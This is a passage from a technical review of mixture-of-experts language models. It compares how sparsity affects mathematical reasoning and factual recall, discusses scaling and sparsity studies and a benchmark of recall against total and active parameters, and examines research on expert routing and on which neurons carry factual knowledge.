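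Repetition probably doesn't explain the decline in mathematics, because Nakamura's team used only about half of most mathematical sources and so had little need to repeat them. But it may have contributed to the decline in programming, because those models went through the Python text four times, the point at which Jha and colleagues found that repetition began to hurt MoE models. The programming result is therefore weaker confirmation than it first appears. Strong dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, also reduces overfitting. With it, MoE models beat dense ones even after more than 64 repetitions.

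Some small MoE models need more training. Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026), in *Slicing and Dicing*, found that MoE models with 10 million and 20 million active parameters did worse than dense ones under the standard data budget. The MoE models gave results similar to those of larger models, in which experts helped, when trained on 20 and 5 times as much text, respectively. The study measured prediction loss rather than mathematical ability, but it shows that too little training can look like a failure of the architecture.

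The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, is another possible cause of the decline in mathematics. Nakamura and colleagues used the same peak rate for all their main runs. In side experiments, they found that models trained with lower rates were better at mathematics than others with the same pretraining loss, while recall barely changed. *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* (2026) reports that the best learning rate falls, and the best batch size rises, as models use a smaller share of their experts. Each expert then receives fewer tokens per update, which makes its updates noisier. The shared rate may therefore have been too high for the sparsest models, which would have hurt their mathematics. The side experiments all used 16 experts, so they don't rule this out.

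On balance, the evidence points to a lack of suitable training more than to a limit of experts themselves. The direct test would be to tune each model separately and train it on much more mathematical text, but this has not yet been done.

### Reinforcement learning and more computation at test time

A pretrained model rarely reasons as well as it could, so further training might remove the decline. Nakamura and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with GRPO, a method that has the model write several solutions to each problem (five in this case) and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They went through the GSM8K training set 15 times. Accuracy rose overall, but models with too many experts still did worse than those near the optimum. Training on a different set of mathematics problems gave the same result.

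They also gave the models more computation at test time by having each one write 128 solutions to every problem and taking the most frequent answer as final. This voting raised scores too, but the decline remained.

When the team increased the number of solutions further, the decline gradually eased in models with eight active experts but grew worse in models with two. Reinforcement learning changed the trend somewhat when the team had left GSM8K-related problems out of pretraining, but they did not investigate this further.

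These were also small tests. The reinforcement learning consisted of 105 updates on primary-school problems, and each solution in the voting test could have at most 1,024 tokens. Developers of current reasoning models train them for far longer, on harder problems, and let them write much longer solutions. The experiments show that brief additional training doesn't repair the decline, but not what happens at that larger scale.

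Voting also makes limited use of extra computation, because no solution can build on another. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, tested longer reasoning instead. They gave models from the Qwen1.5 family worked GSM8K examples of different lengths, which led the models to write shorter or longer solutions. Accuracy rose roughly in line with length. The largest dense model, with 14 billion parameters, rose from 20% to 70%, while the smallest, with 0.5 billion, rose only from 1% to 5%. The one MoE model gained more accuracy per word than the team would have expected from dense models with the same number of active parameters.

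That fits the earlier point that writing out steps loosens the limits on a narrow model. But one MoE model is weak evidence, and its advantage may come from having more total parameters than the dense models with the same number of active parameters.

### HellaSwag as reasoning and as memorization

Jelassi and colleagues list HellaSwag among the reasoning tasks on which MoE models trail dense ones. Nakamura and colleagues call it a memorization task and find that performance on it keeps improving as experts are added. Both results can be true, because Jelassi and colleagues compared models of equal total size, while Nakamura and colleagues compared models of equal active size.

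Suppose a dense model with 1 billion parameters scores 50% on HellaSwag, an MoE model with 1 billion active and 8 billion total parameters scores 58%, and a dense model with 8 billion parameters scores 62%. Adding experts then raises the score by 8 points but leaves the MoE model 4 points behind the dense model of the same total size. Wael's tiny models ranked in the same order by prediction loss. Abnar and colleagues found that HellaSwag scores closely followed pretraining loss at every level of sparsity, so the order should be the same on HellaSwag.

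The label "memorization" is harder to defend, because steady improvement with more experts shows only that a task benefits from better text prediction, which could come from knowledge, grammar or anything else that experts learn. In the experiments by Abnar and colleagues, performance on WinoGrande also followed pretraining loss, even though WinoGrande requires more inference than HellaSwag.

Some independent evidence suggests that HellaSwag depends on broad knowledge. *MoE Pathfinder* (2025) found that removing experts from Mixtral, an MoE model with eight experts per layer, especially hurt performance on HellaSwag and two tests of academic and medical knowledge. It suggests that these tasks draw on a broad set of experts. But removing experts can hurt performance for other reasons, so this result doesn't settle the classification either.

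The studies disagree more seriously when models are compared at equal pretraining loss. Jelassi and colleagues found that MoE models did better on world knowledge and about as well on reasoning. Nakamura and colleagues found that sparser models did about as well on recall and worse on mathematics. Abnar and colleagues found that sparsity had no effect on most tasks, but that sparser models did slightly worse on reading comprehension. In all three studies, sparser models were relatively stronger at recall than at tasks that depend more on working through a problem or a passage, but the studies disagree about which of these two abilities sparsity leaves unchanged.

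The text used to measure loss may account for this. Matching models on their loss over fact-heavy text roughly matches them on knowledge, so any difference appears in reasoning. Using worked mathematics instead matches them on reasoning and leaves the difference in recall. Testing one set of models on both kinds of text would show whether this is the reason.

### The best sparsity depends on what stays fixed

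Several teams have looked for the best sparsity, meaning the share of experts left unused, and their answers seem to conflict. Abnar and colleagues trained models with sparsities from 0% to 98%. With a fixed compute budget, pretraining loss fell as sparsity rose, as long as total size could grow. The best models had more total parameters but fewer active ones, which let them train on more text. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found the same pattern in its own runs.

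When total size was also fixed, extreme sparsity was no longer always best, because it left small models with too little computation per token. A dense design was best for models of up to about 500 million parameters at most computation budgets. The best sparsity rose with model size and fell as the computation budget grew.

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts*, fitted a formula for loss to 446 training runs. The formula gives an optimal share of active parameters that falls from 43% for a model with 20 billion total parameters to 20% for one with 1 trillion. When the amount of computation is also taken into account, the recommended share drops to 5–9%. The largest model they used to check the formula had 9 billion parameters, so the figure for 1 trillion is a long extrapolation.

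| Study | What stayed fixed | What the study found |
|---|---|---|
| Abnar and colleagues | Computation budget | Loss fell with more sparsity, up to 98% |
| Abnar and colleagues | Computation budget and total size | The best sparsity depended on size and budget |
| Li and colleagues | Active parameters | Loss was still falling at the highest ratio tested, with 128 times as many total as active expert parameters |
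| Zhao and colleagues | Total size and training text | Lowest predicted loss with 20% to 43% of parameters active |
| Nakamura and colleagues | Training text, width and active experts | Loss kept falling, but mathematics peaked near 20 tokens per total parameter |

Most of the apparent conflict comes from mixing two comparisons. Adding experts to a model of fixed active size lowers its loss, while reducing the computation in a model of fixed total size eventually raises it. A developer with plenty of memory but little computation therefore has reason to choose a sparser model than a developer with plenty of computation but little memory.

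*Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025) reports that a carefully designed MoE model can outperform a dense model with the same total parameters and training compute. Like the result from Ludziejewski and colleagues, this is evidence against the view that experts are only a lower-compute substitute for a dense model.

Except for the last row, the table reports loss, and the design with the lowest loss may not be the best for reasoning. Loss and benchmark scores also diverged in a study of models that process images and text. In *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity*, Kilian, Mkrtchyan and colleagues (2026) let the router choose empty experts that do no work, so that easy tokens could use less computation and difficult ones more. Each token still used two working experts on average. Training loss fell as the share of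 empty choices rose, but the average score on ten benchmarks peaked when about half the choices were empty. With three-quarters empty, the score was below that of the ordinary design. Total size and average computation stayed the same at a given model scale, so Nakamura's two causes can't be the only reasons for loss and benchmark scores to diverge.

### Activating more experts for harder problems

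If reasoning needs more computation per token, activating more experts should help most on the hardest problems. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts for Compositional Generalization* using SRAVEN, a set of artificial puzzles in which a model must work out the rules behind a three-by-three grid. They made the puzzles harder by combining more rules, up to eight, and tested the models on combinations missing from the training data. Each model had eight experts per layer.

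Models with one active expert did worst at every level of difficulty. Two active experts were enough for easy puzzles, but models with two fell behind on harder ones. From four rules upward, the best number of active experts was roughly equal to the number of rules. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so those with more active experts also did more computation. The harder puzzles may have required only that extra computation, so the result doesn't establish that each expert had learned one rule.

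The team then changed the number of active experts without retraining the models. They asked Mixtral to write short texts that combined several language skills. With its usual two active experts, the model got perfect scores on texts combining one or two skills and zero on those combining four. With four or five active experts, it got full marks on 20% of the four-skill tasks, but its results on the easy tasks dropped sharply. The 20% has a standard error of 20 percentage points, so it is hardly distinguishable from zero.

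Nakamura and colleagues tried the same change on GSM8K, using a model trained with 2 of 128 experts active. Doubling the number of active experts sometimes improved accuracy on single attempts, but the original setting was best when answers were chosen by voting over many solutions. The model had not been trained with that many experts active, so this result is little evidence about training with more active experts from the start. In their main experiments, models trained that way did better at mathematics.

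*Uncovering Intra-expert Activation Sparsity for Efficient Mixture-of-Expert Model Execution* (2026) describes reducing computation inside the active experts of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B by switching off some of their neurons. HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC Challenge scores held up reasonably well until 95% of the neurons were off. GSM8K scores dropped sharply with far fewer neurons off, then stayed roughly constant up to 95%.

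This fits the view that mathematics depends more on active computation than commonsense tests do. But the tests also differ in format. In HellaSwag a model ranks a few given endings, whereas in GSM8K it must write a solution, and one early wrong token can make the rest wrong. The damage was indeed concentrated, with 5% of tokens accounting for 55% of the measured change in the model's predictions.

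### Reasoning in very sparse released models

Sparsity evidently doesn't prevent strong reasoning, and current models are hard to square with a blanket claim that experts don't help it. Nakamura and colleagues themselves note that Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 are all MoE models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a model built for reasoning, has 128 experts in each of its 36 layers, according to *Eigenvectors of Experts are Training-free Non-collapsing Routers* (2026). Models of this kind solve competition problems much harder than those in GSM8K.

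These models also avoid the conditions under which Nakamura's models declined. Marin uses only about 4% of its parameters for each token, but that is still 23 billion, more than 20 times as many as Nakamura's widest models used with two active experts. To reach 20 tokens per total parameter, a model of Marin's size would need about 10.7 trillion tokens, 86 times as many as Nakamura's team used. Large developers now train on about that much text. They also do much more reinforcement learning and let their models write much longer solutions.

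The success of these models doesn't show that their unused experts improved their reasoning, though. A less sparse model with the same training might reason better still, and developers may accept some loss in reasoning because sparse models cost less to run. *Eigenvectors of Experts are Training-free Non-collapsing Routers* reports that certain experts can be removed from gpt-oss models without harming their performance on reasoning tasks, while removing experts at random does substantial damage. This hints that reasoning needs only some of the experts. But the experts that can be removed after training may still have been useful during it, for instance by learning material that would otherwise have taken up capacity in the experts that reasoning needs.

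## Factual accuracy of released models against total and active parameters

Controlled experiments stop at a few tens of billions of parameters, while some released models exceed a trillion. Comparing released models can show whether recall still follows total parameters at that scale, but these models also differ in many ways besides size.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, by Bojie Li of the startup Pine AI, tests 201 models on 1,400 factual questions. Li mainly wanted to estimate the undisclosed sizes of closed models, so he first measured how recall depends on size in 93 open-weight models (models whose weights are public) with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters.

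### Seven tiers of obscurity

GPT-5 generated 401 of the questions. Most of these are easy, because a model can only generate questions about facts it can recall. For harder questions, Li drew 557 from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and 345 from records of computer science researchers. He left out questions whose answers can be worked out from a rule, such as arithmetic on dates.

Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of obscurity using six "landmark" models: Qwen models with 0.5, 7.6, 32 and 235 billion parameters, Kimi K2.5 with about 1 trillion, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose size Google has not disclosed. Each question went into the tier of the first landmark to answer it correctly, or into tier 7 if none did. The capital of Norway is in tier 1, the founding year of the town of Eliot in Maine is in tier 5, and the country that contains Tadekho Hill (Canada) is in tier 7. Li dropped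 about 15% of the candidate questions because a smaller landmark got them right and a larger one got them wrong, which he took as a sign of ambiguity. A later audit removed another 89, mostly about people or places that share a name, leaving 1,311.

A model's score is the average of its accuracy in the seven tiers. Wrong answers and refusals count as zero. On the questions about researchers, an answer gets half credit if it names the right field but gives no paper, institution or other detail specific to the person.

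Models become able to answer the questions in each tier at a different size. A tenfold increase in parameters raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points in tier 1, 30 in tier 4 and 2 in tier 7. Average accuracy across the tiers rises almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. This linear trend depends partly on how Li spaced the tiers, so it isn't a law of how models store facts.

### Total and active size as predictors

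Li fitted the line

$$A=\alpha\log_{10}N+\beta$$

where $A$ is accuracy as a fraction and $N$ is the number of parameters in billions.

| Models | Number | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Variation in accuracy explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 52 | 0.151 | 0.245 | 88% |
| MoE, by total parameters | 41 | 0.145 | 0.282 | 67% |
| MoE, by active parameters | 41 | 0.144 | 0.453 | 41% |
| All, by total parameters | 93 | 0.159 | 0.242 | 91% |

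At 100 billion total parameters, $\log_{10}N$ is 2, so the formulas predict about 57% for an MoE model (0.145 × 2 + 0.282) and about 55% for a dense one (0.151 × 2 + 0.245). The dense formula reaches 57% at about 146 billion parameters.

The difference is much larger between models with the same number of active parameters. At 10 billion active parameters, the predicted accuracy is about 60% for an MoE model and 40% for a dense one. This is expected if the capacity claim is correct.

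Total parameters explain more of the variation among MoE models than active parameters do, but the gap between 67% and 41% overstates the difference. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) re-analyzed the study's first version in *Sanity-checking incompressible knowledge probes* and pointed out that most of the MoE models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, which is too narrow a range to explain much of the variation. The slopes in the table are almost identical, so the gap comes almost entirely from the wider spread of total sizes. The typical error in predicted accuracy is about 25% smaller with total parameters than with active ones.

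Sturb and LawrenceC prefer to measure how well accuracy predicts size. The median error was a factor of 1.49 for total parameters and 1.69 for active parameters. But this measure favors active parameters, because they vary less and are therefore easier to guess. Fitting total and active parameter counts in one regression would be a fairer test. Stanford AIMS's *IKP* page provides the models' answers to individual questions, which would help with that regression.

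Differences in range also explain why size appears to matter more for dense models (88%) than for MoE models (67%). The dense models start at 135 million parameters, while the smallest model labeled as MoE has 26 billion.

### Dense and MoE models from the same family

Some developers have released a dense model and an MoE model of similar total size in the same generation, probably trained on similar data. Li lists scores for three such pairs. The last two columns use the slope of the dense formula to estimate the gap within each pair, first if recall depends on total size and then if it depends on active size.

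| Family | Dense size | MoE size (total, active) | Accuracy (dense, MoE) | Gap | Expected from total size | Expected from active size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 30 billion, 3 billion | 46.6%, 44.8% | −1.8 | −0.4 | −15.5 |
| Qwen3.5 | 27 billion | 35 billion, 3 billion | 51.8%, 54.8% | +3.0 | +1.7 | −14.4 |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 26 billion, 4 billion | 47.0%, 45.2% | −1.8 | −1.2 | −13.4 |

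Predictions based on total parameters come within 1.5 points of all three gaps, while those based on active parameters miss each gap by more than 11 points. Three pairs are a small sample, but they are better evidence than the fits to all the models because the models within a pair differ in fewer other ways.

The pairs also cast doubt on the overall advantage of MoE models. After adjusting for total size, the MoE models are ahead in one pair and behind in two, with an average difference close to zero. In the Qwen3 pair, the dense model's entire lead comes from tier 3, where it has an unfair advantage because it is the landmark that defined the tier. Across the other six tiers combined, the two models perform nearly equally.

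Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Maverick come closer to isolating the effect of the number of experts. Both use 17 billion parameters per token, but Scout has 16 routed experts per MoE layer and 109 billion total parameters, while Maverick has 128 routed experts per MoE layer and 402 billion total parameters. Scout scored 48.8% and Maverick 64.3%. The MoE formula predicts a gain of about 8 points for this increase in size, about half the actual gain of 15.5 points. Meta trained the two models separately, so other differences may account for the rest.

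### Recall stays level while reasoning improves

If facts take up space in the weights, newer models should recall no more than older ones of the same size, unless developers find a denser way to store facts. Reasoning could improve at the same size, because a better method can replace a worse one.

Li tested this by adding release date to the regression. For comparison, he did the same with developers' published scores on four other benchmarks. SimpleQA has short factual questions, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science problems, and MMLU and MMLU-Pro have exam questions that mix knowledge with reasoning.

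| Test | Open-weight models | Variation explained by size | Change per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li's probes | 93 | 91% | +0.09 points |
| SimpleQA | 10 | 90% | +0.03 points |
| MMLU | 30 | 71% | +0.58 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 69% | +0.82 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 52% | +1.99 points |

At these rates, a model of unchanged size would gain about 24 points a year on GPQA Diamond but only about 1 point on the probes. In a more detailed regression on 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the estimated monthly change on the probes was 0.13 points (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33).

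The finding held when Sturb and LawrenceC independently repeated the first version's analysis with controls for developer and model family, without the landmark models, and under different scoring rules. The monthly change always stayed within 0.4 points of zero.

General capability and factual recall can diverge widely. Willison (2026) notes that Qwen 3.8 27B came within one point of models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters on a general index of AI capability. But Li's formula for all models predicts a score of about 47% on the probes at 27 billion parameters and 70% at 753 billion.

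These comparisons support the view that total size matters more for recall than for reasoning. They leave open whether experts improve reasoning, because the regression holds size fixed and varies the date. GPQA scores may have risen because newer models write longer solutions or train on more science problems, whatever their architecture. The SimpleQA figures come from only ten models, and developers choose which scores to publish.

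### Refusals, training data and the choice of questions

Probe scores depend on how often a model declines to answer as well as on which facts it can recall. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 60.1% when answering directly and 77.3% when it could reason first, with the same weights. On tier 5 questions, it answered 34% correctly and 2% incorrectly in direct mode, and declined the rest. With reasoning, it answered 84% correctly and 12% incorrectly. Its direct score was below the 74.8% scored by DeepSeek V4 Flash, which is less than a fifth of its size.

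V4 Pro is also the only open-weight model in the study well above a trillion parameters. The formula for all models predicts 75% at its size, so the top of the curve looks accurate or badly wrong depending on V4 Pro's mode.

Li excluded some models from the 93 because they refused unusually often or appeared to have lost knowledge in later training. These exclusions are reasonable, but they make the fit look better. In the regression on 100 models, size alone explained 81% of the variation instead of 91%.

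Training also affects accuracy. Qwen3.5's MoE model with 35 billion parameters scored 10 points higher than Qwen3's with 30 billion, although both use 3 billion per token. The difference in total size would account for only 1 point. The data probably matter most for facts that few texts mention. For entities with Wikipedia articles in many languages, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47% of the time. Li attributes this gap to what texts usually mention. For example, most texts about a famous bridge give its name, but few say when it opened. Two models of the same size could therefore score differently just because one trained on more local history.

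Li's test is biased toward total size by the way its questions were filtered. Li ranked the landmark models by total size and dropped questions that a smaller one answered and a larger one missed. These models included the dense Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 235B, an MoE model that uses only 22 billion parameters per token. The filter therefore removed any question that the dense model answered and the MoE model missed, even if the dense model succeeded because it does more computation. Li found that the fit held up when he predicted each model from the others, but that check used the same filtered questions.

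Li's list mislabels OpenAI's two gpt-oss MoE models as dense, but this mistake is less serious. Their scores, 56.4% and 43.5%, are within one percentage point of the dense line, so moving them to the MoE group would hardly change the comparison.

The study's history is another reason for caution. Sturb and LawrenceC found that the first version raised negative tier scores to zero, contrary to its text, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems cut the estimated size of GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li replied that he had produced the paper, code and data with AI agents in about four days and had released it knowing it was premature. The revised version drops the penalty for wrong answers, which had produced the negative scores. Its estimate for GPT-5.5 is about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range from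 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

These swings affect estimates for closed models much more than they affect the comparison between total and active parameters. In the first version, total size explained 79% of the variation among MoE models and active size explained 51%, so total size was the better predictor there too, by a similar margin.

A second benchmark, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), could help separate knowledge from willingness to answer. It measures recall on 6,000 questions across 42 topics and, separately, whether models recognize the limits of their knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company behind the benchmark, charted accuracy against total parameters at launch and now also plots how often open-weight models give wrong answers when they should have declined. But a chart against total parameters alone can't show whether total or active size is the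 better predictor.

### How much an expert weight is worth

Three kinds of evidence give different results for how well an MoE model stores facts compared with a dense model of the same total size. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with invented biographies, the MoE model stored 1.3 times less per parameter. In Jelassi and colleagues' pretraining runs, it stored about the same amount. MoE models apparently stored more in Bojie Li's probes, where they scored 2 to 4 points higher.

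A difference of a few points on the probes corresponds to a large difference in parameters, so the results disagree less than they appear to. The table shows each result on the same scale, converted with Bojie Li's slopes on the assumption that a model with less capacity recalls as much as a proportionally smaller one.

| Evidence | Dense model equivalent to a 100-billion-parameter MoE model | Difference on the probes |
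|---|---|---|
| Biographies, 100 exposures per fact | 67 billion | −2.7 points |
| Biographies, 1,000 exposures per fact | 77 billion | −1.7 points |
| Pretraining by Jelassi and colleagues | about 100 billion | about 0 |
| Probes, separate fits | 146 billion | +2.5 points |
| Probes, adjusted for date and reasoning mode | 104 billion | +0.2 points |

The whole range is about 5 points. Individual models often differ from the score predicted by their size by more than 5 points, since the 90% prediction range extends about 8 points in either direction.

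The last row comes from the regression on 100 models, which estimates one slope for both architectures and adjusts for release date and for whether a model reasons before answering. The MoE advantage nearly disappears in this regression, as it does in the same-family pairs. The advantage probably reflects differences between the models' developers and training rather than a benefit of experts. Comparing the separate fits is also unreliable because the two groups only partly overlap in size. Apart from two versions of Hermes with 405 billion parameters, no dense model on Li's list exceeds 123 billion, while many of the MoE models are several times larger.

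The biography results may differ from the others because of how the models were trained and tested. Allen-Zhu and Li gave their models more random facts than they could hold, so any inefficiency in storage showed up as lost facts. Jelassi and colleagues trained on ordinary text and measured benchmark accuracy, which doesn't necessarily fall when a model has somewhat less capacity. They may also have missed a small penalty, since a 1.3-fold difference in capacity would be hard to see on a plot of scores against model size.

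The architectures also differed. The controlled studies used only one or two large experts per token. Many released models follow DeepSeekMoE's design, with more, smaller experts and sometimes shared ones. These models may waste less capacity.

MoE models may also learn facts more slowly than dense models. The tenfold loss that Allen-Zhu later reported after 100 exposures would lower probe accuracy by about 15 points, and the drop should be most visible on obscure facts. The same-family pairs show no such drop, even in tier 4, where accuracy depends most strongly on size. There, the MoE models scored 33%, 55% and 35%, against 29%, 49% and 34% for their dense counterparts. The training data for released models may repeat even obscure facts often enough for the MoE models to catch up, or developers may have found training settings that avoid the problem.

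The best reading is that a weight in an expert adds about as much recall as a weight in a dense model, or perhaps a quarter less when the model is close to full. Bojie Li's result is, as he says, consistent with facts being stored across all the experts, but accuracy scores alone can't establish where facts are stored.

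## Which experts a fact depends on

To find the experts a fact depends on, researchers can record which experts the router chooses, or deactivate some experts and see which questions the model can no longer answer correctly. Routing records are easier to collect, but the first ones from a large open MoE model showed little sign that experts specialize by subject.

### What routers respond to

In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) checked whether any of Mixtral's eight experts per layer had specialized in subjects such as mathematics, biology or philosophy. In the first, middle and last layers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers used the experts in nearly the same proportions. Only a set of machine-generated mathematics problems differed, and only slightly. The router seemed to respond more to the form of the text than to its subject. The word "self" in Python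 code often went to the same expert, as did the spaces that indent a line. Consecutive tokens also tended to share experts. In the middle layer, they had the same first-choice expert 24% to 28% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance.

*OpenMoE* (2024) reports something similar for another early model. Text from different subject areas spread evenly over the experts, while particular tokens went to only a few fixed ones. Those experts could still store facts. If "Ireland" always went to the same two experts, for example, they could hold the model's facts about Ireland. But many names consist of several tokens that also occur elsewhere, such as "Space" and "Needle", so a single token often wouldn't identify which facts are needed.

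OLMoE, an open model with 64 experts per layer and eight active, shows clearer specialization by subject. *OLMoE* (2024) reports how often the model chose each expert for text from a given source. If the choice were random, each expert would be chosen 12.5% of the time. One expert in the first layer processed nearly every token of the scientific papers, while the model spread general web text much more evenly across its experts. The developers ran the same test on Mixtral and again found almost no specialization. They suspect that Mixtral's experts started as copies of a single dense model and stayed similar.

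One expert in a middle layer of OLMoE responded to places and nationalities. The router ranked it first for 95% of occurrences of "Iraq" and 86% of "Egypt". Other experts in the same layer responded mostly to words for family members or to religious words. An expert for place names could process the word "Egypt" without storing any facts about the country, such as its capital. In later layers, the router's choices depended more on the word the model was about to write than on the word it had just read. An expert may therefore be active before "Dublin" because earlier layers have already determined that answer.

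These routing patterns formed early in training. After 20 billion of about 5 trillion training tokens, up to 60% of the router's choices already matched those of the finished model. OLMoE must have learned most of its facts after these patterns were largely set.

### Unrelated features in the same expert

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) suggest why experts are so hard to label. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's internal vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, or feature, ideally responds to one narrow pattern. For every expert in a layer, they found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose that expert, then grouped the features by meaning into about 50 clusters.

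The experts had some thematic coherence, but not much. Each expert's 20 features fell into an average of 10.8 clusters in OLMoE and 11.3 in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. A single-subject expert's features would all fall into one cluster, and random assignment would give about 16.6. One expert, for example, responded both to instructions for the C compiler and to herbs and spices.

Lasy and colleagues suggest two causes. Patterns that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other. Load balancing may also force the router to spread text on one subject over many experts, if each batch of training text covers only a few subjects.

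They also tested how well the current token alone predicts the router's choices. On a scale where 1 is perfect, token statistics scored 0.30 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.56 for OLMoE, while features scored 0.73 and 0.74. Routing by token is therefore a reasonable first description of OLMoE but a poor one of gpt-oss-20b.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) gives a more orderly account, in which experts in early layers handle parts of words, those in middle layers handle grammar, those in deeper layers handle subject knowledge, and those in the last layers handle formatting. Its examples include an OLMoE expert for legal citations, but these are case studies, and an expert that reliably responds to legal citations may also do many other things. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) cites other work in which routing matched human subject categories only weakly.

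Some of the disagreement disappears when researchers analyze neurons instead of experts. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, measured how much each neuron contributes to its layer's output, taking into account the router's weight for its expert. They selected the top 6.25% of neurons for each kind of text, such as medicine or code. Two samples of the same kind shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15% to 24%. Most of these neurons were in experts that also served other subjects. But the router tended to send a subject's tokens to experts that held a disproportionate share of that subject's neurons, which explains why some studies find that experts specialize by subject and others don't.

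Format also mattered, as multiple-choice questions and open-ended text within the same category shared only about 35% of their top neurons. If a model uses mostly different neurons when asked for the same knowledge in another format, a study that tests one format may miss many of the neurons involved. Zhou and colleagues also studied very broad categories and ranked neurons by the size of their contribution, whether or not it favored the right answer. Their results show how a model separates fields such as medicine and code, but not where it stores a single fact such as the capital of Ireland.

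### Fewer features than a dense model

Experts could also change what kind of features a model learns. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained a five-layer MoE model and a dense model with the same number of active parameters on 1 billion tokens of scientific papers, code and stories. They compared the two with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that describes both models with one dictionary of features. In the third layer, they found 910 features specific to the MoE model, 3,226 specific to the dense model and 18,940 shared.

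Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the MoE model learned fewer and more specialized features than the dense model. The counts support "fewer", but the evidence for "more specialized" is weak. Specialized features should be active less often, yet the features specific to the MoE model were active more often than the shared ones, and those specific to the dense model were active less often. The classification of features as shared or model-specific is also uncertain, because the researchers didn't check what the features meant and some classified as shared pointed in opposite directions in the two models.

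Fewer features also do not imply fewer facts. A feature for "name of a country" can help a model recall hundreds of facts, and the facts may be in weights that a study of layer outputs doesn't examine.

### Scoring neurons by their effect on the answer

An expert can be active without helping, so Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, scored neurons by how much they favor the right answer. They adapted a method for dense models that measures the gain in log-probability when a neuron's output joins the token's vector. In the key-value notation introduced earlier, the score of neuron $j$ in expert $i$ is

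$$I_{ij}=\ln p\bigl(w\mid x+g_i(x)\,f(x\cdot k_{ij})\,v_{ij}\bigr)-\ln p(w\mid x)$$

Here $w$ is the right answer, and $p(w\mid x)$ is the probability the model would give $w$ if it predicted directly from the vector $x$, skipping the remaining layers. The added term is the neuron's value, scaled by how well its key matches and by the router's weight for its expert. If adding this term raises the probability of "Dublin" from 2% to 3%, the score is $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41.

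The method counts only a neuron's direct contribution to the answer, which favors late layers. A neuron that identifies Ireland as a country, and so lets a later layer find Dublin, may score zero. In Qwen1.5-MoE, the last five of the 24 layers produced about half of the total gain.

Li and colleagues also use the scores to argue that MoE models process knowledge more efficiently per layer. They report an advantage of 31% in their abstract and 37% in their introduction, but their table implies 51% for Qwen1.5-MoE over the dense Qwen1.5-7B. They calculate efficiency by dividing the total gain from feed-forward blocks by the number of layers, and most of the difference comes from the layer counts. The MoE model's total gain is only 13% higher (7.36 against 6.49), but the table lists it with 24 layers and the dense model with 32. Mixtral and the dense Mistral both have 32 layers, and their efficiency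 is nearly identical (0.212 and 0.211). The figures are therefore poor evidence that experts make a layer more efficient.

### Shared and routed experts together

In a more informative experiment, Li and colleagues switched off parts of Qwen1.5-MoE. Each layer has a shared expert and 60 routed ones, four of which are active. They tested the model on 12 relations, such as country and capital, and counted how often the right answer was among the ten most probable next tokens.

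| Experts left active | Right answer in the top ten |
|---|---|
| First-choice routed expert only | 0% |
| Shared expert only | 3% |
| Shared expert and second choice | 4% |
| Shared expert and first choice | 82% |
| Shared expert and first two choices | 83% |
| Shared expert and all four choices (normal) | 85% |

The shared expert and one routed expert together do almost as well as the full set, but neither is much use alone. Li and colleagues interpret this to mean that the shared expert does general work, such as recognizing that the question is about Canada, while routed experts supply specifics, such as Ottawa.

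The table is compatible with that account but doesn't establish it. The model trained with the shared expert always on, so switching it off disrupts everything the model does. The result for the shared expert alone has the same weakness.

The study also found that about 75% of the 100 highest-scoring neurons were in shared experts, which is harder to reconcile with the addressing claim. A shared expert is as large as the four active routed experts combined, so it has only half of the active expert neurons in a layer. If the scores indicate where facts are stored, many facts are in the shared expert, which is active for every token regardless of routing.

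### Blocking the top experts for a relation

For each relation, Li and colleagues found the experts that contained the most high-scoring neurons and blocked the top 1, 5 or 10. They measured the effect with mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the right answer in the model's ranking. The score is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The table shows the score before and after blocking ten experts.

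| Relation | Qwen1.5-MoE | OLMoE | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country and capital | 0.71 → 0.40 | 1.00 → 0.76 | 1.00 → 0.93 |
| Country and language | 0.94 → 0.92 | 0.96 → 0.68 | 0.98 → 0.97 |
| Name and birthplace | 0.85 → 0.81 | 0.82 → 0.60 | 0.87 → 0.87 |
| Fruit and inside color | 0.74 → 0.60 | 0.76 → 0.41 | 0.74 → 0.56 |
| Word and first letter | 0.96 → 0.92 | 0.79 → 0.48 | 1.00 → 0.99 |
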